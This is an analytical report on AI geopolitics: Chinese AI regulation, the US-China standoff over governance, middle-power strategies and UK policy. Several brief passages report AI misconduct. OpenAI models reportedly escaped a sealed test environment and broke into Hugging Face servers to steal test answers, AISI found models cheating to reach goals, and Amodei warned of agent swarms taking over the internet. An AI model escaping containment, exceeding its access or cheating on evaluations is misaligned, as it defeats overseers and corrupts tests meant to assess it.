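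Kynge declines to say who has the better strategy, because the two countries are pursuing different goals. China promotes cheap, efficient models that anyone can adapt. US labs mostly keep their models' weights private, partly to protect their work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and partly because the US military relies on the technology. The contrast is becoming less sharp now that Nvidia has released an open model, Nemotron 3.5, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has called for lower American barriers to open-source AI.

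### The rules inside China

China has no single AI law. Its regulators have instead issued separate measures for particular uses of the technology, as HSF Kramer sets out:

| Subject | Issued | Main demands on providers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | Take responsibility for the algorithms' security and disclose the rules behind them |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | Review algorithms and keep the technology secure and controllable |
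| Generative AI | July 2023 | Ensure information security and prevent discrimination |
| Labelling | March 2025 | Mark AI-generated content visibly where it could mislead, and in the file's metadata |
| Human-like chatbots | December 2025 (draft) | Protect users' data, limit emotional dependency and safeguard minors |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the main enforcer. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse in 2025, the authorities took down more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content they considered illegal or harmful. These measures apply to services that companies offer in China, so they don't bind, for example, a hospital in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers.

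Kynge deals with this system in one sentence, writing that "human control" in China effectively means control by key Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. The phrase was already in use in 2021, when an expert committee under China's science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats this as an early sign of concern about the safety of advanced AI, but cautions that the text was non-binding and came from one ministry.

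More recent evidence mostly supports Kynge. People close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Chinese labs gave low priority to the risk of an advanced system escaping human control, although some safety institutions had begun to take an interest. But AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. Both accounts can be true, because a party that insists on controlling AI has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

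### Why the two powers don't agree on rules

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), explains why Washington and Beijing have not agreed on limits, even if they share that fear. Most of the leading companies are American, so Washington can regulate them at home if it wants to and gains little from an international agreement that constrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its labs' confidential weights and training methods. Both governments also hope that AGI would bring an advantage no rival could match, and fear what would happen if the other got it first.

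K3 weakens the point about China somewhat. Once Moonshot published the weights, foreign testers could examine the model without Beijing's permission. But K3's training methods are still partly secret, and a treaty on frontier AI would also have to cover unreleased models.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too costly. They interviewed crisis experts and studied three earlier cases:

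- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once. Experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments went on to create the Financial Stability Board and agree new capital rules for banks.
- **WannaCry**, a ransomware attack in 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The UK reorganised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job of acting.
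- **COVID-19** killed millions of people, yet governments argued over its origins and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate, and the pandemic produced little lasting machinery for handling the next global threat.

The paper concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its causes are clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, it falls in a field with respected experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Only one of the cases is a clear international success, so the evidence for these four conditions is limited. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which the paper mentions in passing, did most of its damage in the Soviet Union but still led to binding international conventions, so equal harm may help without being necessary.

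Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare by drafting treaties in advance and agreeing "red lines" that would trigger action. There is a precedent in the amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling. American officials had a draft ready years before countries adopted the amendment in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want emergency lines between rival governments, faster exchange of information between companies and states, and formal powers for national AI safety institutes in a crisis. They want developers to build in "kill switches" that shut a model down. These would work on models that a company hosts itself, but nobody could use one to stop every downloaded copy of K3.

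A real failure in July 2026 fell far short of the crisis they have in mind. During an internal test, OpenAI models reportedly escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test's answers. Chatham House's July comment treats this as a serious warning, but notes that both companies published few details and that cynics accused OpenAI of exaggerating. The harm was confined to American companies and the facts were in dispute, so Beijing had little reason to see it as a shared emergency.

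Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best", since it would be better to agree before anything goes wrong. It also depends on governments still being able to respond after the first major AI crisis. Governments can rescue failed banks, but they might not be able to recover if an AI system escaped human control.

### Anthropic's warning and the rivalry

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, Veiga reported for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In an article published the same day, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and called for measures to restrict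 China's progress. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, dismissed this as a company attacking its competitors.

Krasodomski's September comment accepted Anthropic's warning but did not support escalating the rivalry. A serious reply from Amodei's side is that holding China back could give American labs enough of a lead to slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. That argument holds only if the labs actually slow down. The Hugging Face incident involved an American model in an American lab, so restrictions on China would not have prevented it. Such restrictions could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate on the dangers that American labs cannot manage alone.

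In December, Krasodomski (2026) called for global guardrails against loss of control of AI, supported by both the US and China, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. The March paper, which Krasodomski co-wrote, had described such coordination as close to impossible. There had been some movement toward talks between the two publications. The Center for American Progress (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead a US delegation to an AI dialogue with China before Xi's planned visit in late September, although another report denied that the dialogue would take place. Even a successful meeting would have fallen far short of a binding, verifiable agreement, which the two governments will resist, according to the March paper.

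### Is China's governance drive self-serving?

Some analysts think Beijing's talk of cooperation deserves little trust. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, calls China's campaign "largely self-serving". It argues that China promotes openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research, and that it wants to spread standards that ignore political and human rights. It also calls Xi's complaint about national security hypocritical, given Beijing's own restrictions on rare earths.

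Kynge would accept much of this. The August comment says plainly that China wants to make the rules and that the Party would be in control. The disagreement is about whether the campaign will work. The Strategist points to a treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries supported it, and even those that had argued for binding rules did not. But that treaty offered only obligations, while WAICO offers training and comes alongside models that countries can use at once. China's self-interest doesn't make these worthless to a government with few alternatives. Graylin and colleagues similarly judge that the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong to conclude that other countries should stay away.

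The weak point in Kynge's argument is the step from using Chinese models to accepting Chinese rules. A government can download Qwen without joining WAICO or owing Beijing anything. Telecoms equipment ties a customer to its maker through repairs and upgrades, but an open-weight model keeps working even if relations with China worsen. Kynge shows that Chinese models are popular and that China has founded WAICO, but not that the models' popularity will give China influence through the organisation.

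China's influence is easier to see in technical standards, where it has led work on an international guideline for managing the risks of generative AI. HSF Kramer describes this as the first time China has led the drafting of a global standard in the field. WAICO may become more important later. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right that crises strengthen existing institutions, WAICO's modest programme matters less than the fact that 29 governments would already have a place to meet in Shanghai when a crisis came.

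## Europe, the UK and other middle powers

Most governments will never build a frontier model, so they have to decide whose models to use and on what terms. In the spring of 2025, Washington and several American technology companies pressed them to choose quickly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the race would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. OpenAI offered to help other countries build on "democratic AI rails", in coordination with the US government.

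Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) argued that countries did not have to choose between the US and China. Many had dealt with rival great powers for decades without picking a side, and AI was still so little used in May 2025 that few governments had a pressing reason to commit. They also remembered the previous twenty years, when American companies built much of the world's digital infrastructure almost unchallenged and governments had bruising legal and political disputes with them.

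The comment sorts technologies by how much control a country can realistically expect. Europe will probably go on depending on foreign suppliers for cloud computing, chips, batteries and rare earths, so governments should demand open software and compatible systems that let them change supplier later. Countries can expect more control over digital identity, payments and public data systems, which India and Brazil have built for a fraction of what richer countries spent. For AI itself, the comment proposes "Public AI", in which middle powers would champion public models that run on shared infrastructure and would make openness and interoperability compulsory. It concedes that this "may be a moonshot".

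India's and Brazil's public payment systems are encouraging, but they are weak precedents for public AI. A payment system needs little computing power, and a government can require its banks to join. A public model would need thousands of expensive chips, and the comment doesn't say who would pay. Users could also leave whenever a foreign model improved.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues nearly the opposite, that failing to use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty because countries without them will depend on countries that have them. The argument is strongest for uses such as cyber defence, where a lag of a few months could matter.

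### The sovereign AI paper

Nine months later, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) set a more modest aim. They argue that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the US and China, but that a middle power can still choose what to depend on and get something in return.

The Chatham House team compared national AI strategies with news reports, company announcements and academic work. It chose countries that invest in and use AI in different ways and have some prospect of cooperating with their neighbours, particularly in Europe and Southeast Asia. It then checked its findings in workshops and informal, anonymous interviews with people who build sovereign AI.

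This method works well for finding out what governments plan, but not whether the plans work. Having a national AI plan was one of the criteria for selection, so the paper can't show whether countries that pursued sovereign AI did better than those that didn't. People whose job is to build sovereign AI are also unlikely to say that it wastes money. The listed participants came from France, Belgium, the UK, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, but the paper's main success stories come from the Netherlands, Taiwan, the UAE and Japan.

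The Chatham House paper divides what a country needs into primary and secondary building blocks. The primary ones are the technical foundations of data, compute and models. The secondary ones are energy, infrastructure, industry, talent and public trust. The paper puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the US, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK. The US has well over 5,000 data centres and China just over 400.

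The investment figures show how far Britain trails the US, but they are a bad guide to its standing against China. They put the UK at almost half the Chinese level, although the two countries' models suggest a wider gap. One reason is that the figures cover only private investment, which leaves out Chinese state money. The newer estimates in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, put US private investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion, more than 23 times China's, but the same caution applies to them.

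The authors think middle powers may have the most leverage in energy, because a shortage of electricity could hold back even the US by 2030. Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that make data centres cheaper to run. But a company that dislikes Canada's terms can build in Sweden or Abu Dhabi instead, and the data centre will probably use American chips wherever it is built.

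### Four pathways

A country can **specialise**, trying to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The authors' examples are ASML, which has no rival in the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. They advise governments to concentrate investment on one or two industries in which they are already strong, and to give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. A country could then use its speciality to bargain for guaranteed access to frontier models or compute.

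Building a chokepoint requires a large investment based on a guess about where AI is heading. The authors admit that nobody knows which companies will be the ASMLs of the 2030s. Such a position may also take decades to build, and TSMC has been operating since 1987. A country that has a chokepoint can still face outside pressure over how to use it. US rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the Netherlands does not fully control its own leverage. Vietnam has a more attainable plan, to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 2026). That would bring jobs and income but less leverage than a chokepoint, because customers could replace a supplier with an 8 per cent share.

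**Alignment** means committing fully to either the US or China in return for access, investment and security. The UAE aligned with the US and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project. It used its money, energy and location to win infrastructure and access to advanced models, but few countries can offer as much. According to Chatham House, alignment makes most sense for states that face acute security threats, lack technical capacity or already have close ties to one superpower. Such states should write guarantees of access into bilateral agreements, keep enough experts to evaluate foreign systems, and plan a way out.

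The authors call alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. That bet briefly failed in June 2026, when a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls, according to Brookings. An ally with a written guarantee might have won an exemption, but a ministry that relied on either model would have needed a substitute that day.

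Countries that don't want to depend on a patron and can't dominate a niche alone can share resources and bargain together. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, shared research funding and a common AI Act. The authors say it will not lead in frontier AI. Its €20 billion plan for computing sites is about 5 per cent of Stargate's budget, and its members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. The EU's leverage comes from its market, because companies that want to sell there have to follow its rules. Governments that buy together can also get better terms than they could alone.

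Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". It gives a discouraging account of Europe's computing plans. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion goal for AI gigafactories (very large computing centres). The tender that opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Even together, those sums are a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies are spending in 2026.

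According to the Chatham House paper, sharing works best when partners face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. EU governments still compete over where the computing centres will go and whose national champion will lead, so they lack that discipline. Smaller groups, such as Nordic countries building green data centres together, may find sharing easier.

A country that **hedges** combines suppliers so that it can switch if one becomes unreliable. Japan uses Nvidia chips, American cloud services and American frontier models, but also pays for Japanese-language models for its own government. Singapore is the authors' other example. Open-weight models help because a government can adapt several without depending on one company. The authors consider relying on foreign open models a form of dependence, but much better than relying on closed ones.

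Hedging takes a lot of expertise. Officials may have to make American cloud services, European privacy tools, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together, while avoiding data formats that tie them to one vendor. They may also make Washington, Beijing and Brussels suspicious at the same time. The authors therefore recommend hedging to rich, technically strong countries that face no immediate threat to their existence.

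Japan is broadly aligned with the United States, and it hedges mostly between American and Japanese suppliers. According to Brookings, Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, will develop models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. If Washington withheld chips, Japan would keep its models but struggle to train their successors, so the project offers only partial insurance.

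### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains from critical minerals to models, is hard to place among the four pathways. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, though France had initially opposed this.

Pax Silica resembles sharing, since its members coordinate supplies and can help each other withstand Chinese pressure. But the Chatham House authors describe sharing as a way for middle powers to bargain collectively with the superpowers, and the US convened Pax Silica. Kazakhstan hedged by signing Pax Silica and also joining WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation.

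A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, would rule that out. It describes signing as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether Washington would send it. The draft does not name China, so Brookings worries that it could also cover a project that Europe and Japan ran alone.

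For now, joining Pax Silica is best described as loose alignment. A member moves closer to Washington on minerals and chips but can still use Chinese models and build its own. Under the letter's terms, members would be excluded from rival groups, the main drawback of alignment, without necessarily getting the guaranteed access that makes it worthwhile. They might also lose the option of sharing.

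Brookings recommends working inside Pax Silica on supply chains and outside it on models, data and procurement. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool the work that needs scale and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price. That would help because China, which installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, would win a price war. Governments would also commit to buying from each other's companies. If the plan worked, it would support Bego's forecast of a market with more than two poles. But Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars and admits that the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions.

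Brookings also disagrees with the Chatham House authors' view that countries should use their strengths to bargain. It warns that using Europe's lithography machines or South Korea's memory chips to apply pressure would invite confrontation with Washington. The warning is sensible for open threats, since the US could retaliate by restricting access to processors, models and cloud services. Quietly trading supplies for guaranteed access to these would be less provocative.

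### DeepMind and Britain's options

Google bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab based in London, for around $500 million in 2014. Varela Sandoval and colleagues now call the sale "a major strategic loss" for Britain, though many at the time took it as a vote of confidence in British AI. British research had nurtured the company, and after the sale talented people moved to the US or left universities for better pay. They think a single British-founded frontier lab could be decisive for the country's prospects.

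Their claim that Britain failed to keep DeepMind onshore isn't quite right, because Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London. Britain lost ownership, and with it the chance to decide who gets access to the lab's models. An independent DeepMind might not have stayed at the frontier, though. Even all the private AI investment in the UK in 2024 would have been a small budget for one company competing with Google and OpenAI. DeepMind would probably have needed foreign money anyway, and powers to block a takeover help only if domestic investors can fund the company instead.

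The UK government now has a Sovereign AI unit that works like a venture capital firm. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the unit invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, to build on an existing British strength. Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind under Google's parent company, so the state is buying into a business that came out of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

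Much of Britain's other AI policy leans towards alignment. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan prompted commitments of more than £14 billion in inward investment. This investment brings data centres and jobs, but foreign companies control much of what they build. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, a Chatham House policy paper by Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026), advises Andy Burnham's new government to stop trying to do too much. The sovereign AI paper similarly advises concentrating on one or two areas.

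### The argument over Chinese open models

In July 2026 the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. A Chatham House comment published that month urges Britain not to copy any such restrictions, because they would most hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American labs' fees. It cites an estimate from the venture capital firm a16z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate excludes start-ups that use only closed models, and the comment gives no separate figure for Britain, so the likely damage is uncertain.

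The comment also objects that a ban controls who supplies a model but not how it behaves. It was responding to a serious safety failure that month at OpenAI, an American company.

The supplier can still matter, though. If start-ups depend on Chinese models as heavily as the a16z estimate suggests, replacing those models after a security problem was discovered could be slow and expensive.

A government could respond with limits much narrower than a general ban, such as keeping Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure and public contracts. Britain could adopt these limits without affecting most start-ups, although a firm that sold to both hospitals and retailers might have to maintain two models.

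Drawing the line there makes technical sense. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, but it can't be sure that nobody trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances. That risk may be tolerable in an app that books holidays but not in a water system. Brookings takes a similar position. It accepts that regulators may refuse a Chinese controller in a critical process, whatever its price, but would still use Chinese open models where engineers can adapt them securely and cheaply.

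### Testing models and the G20

The July comment instead favours building on Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI had just published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve a goal. Its April evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already interested other governments, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

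Britain specialises in testing AI models, but this gives it much less power than ASML gives the Netherlands. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, whereas a developer can release a model without AISI's approval. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. Most of these companies are American, so Britain's best asset in AI depends on access that they could withdraw.

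Chatham House's comment *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says Britain and Canada should work together on deploying AI, which both have struggled to do, and that both lack scale. A partnership of two would still be small, but Canada has joined the EU's €150 billion defence purchasing scheme, which shows that a country outside the EU can pay to join a larger group.

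Britain will have a bigger stage when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Burnham had offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out as four guardrails:

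- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, though schools, hospitals and councils will share that money.

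Krasodomski's December comment proposes using this presidency to win American and Chinese support for global guardrails. Under the October comment's approach, a coalition of middle powers could agree common standards for the AI it buys. But the coalition could not inspect a model that an American or Chinese lab was still developing in private, and a lab could lose control of a model before offering it to anyone. Global guardrails would also need Beijing's agreement, which is another reason for Britain not to copy an American ban on Chinese models, since doing so would make it a less credible broker.

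Washington may be just as hard to persuade. In September G20 ministers unanimously backed the Carolina Principles, which TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* attributes partly to a shared American and Chinese interest in limiting outside constraints. Washington might still accept the Manchester Compact, because the compact's guardrails don't obviously require a new regulator. Independent checks on developers would probably be the hardest to agree on. Britain would be in a stronger position to ask for them if its own law gave AISI the power to demand access.
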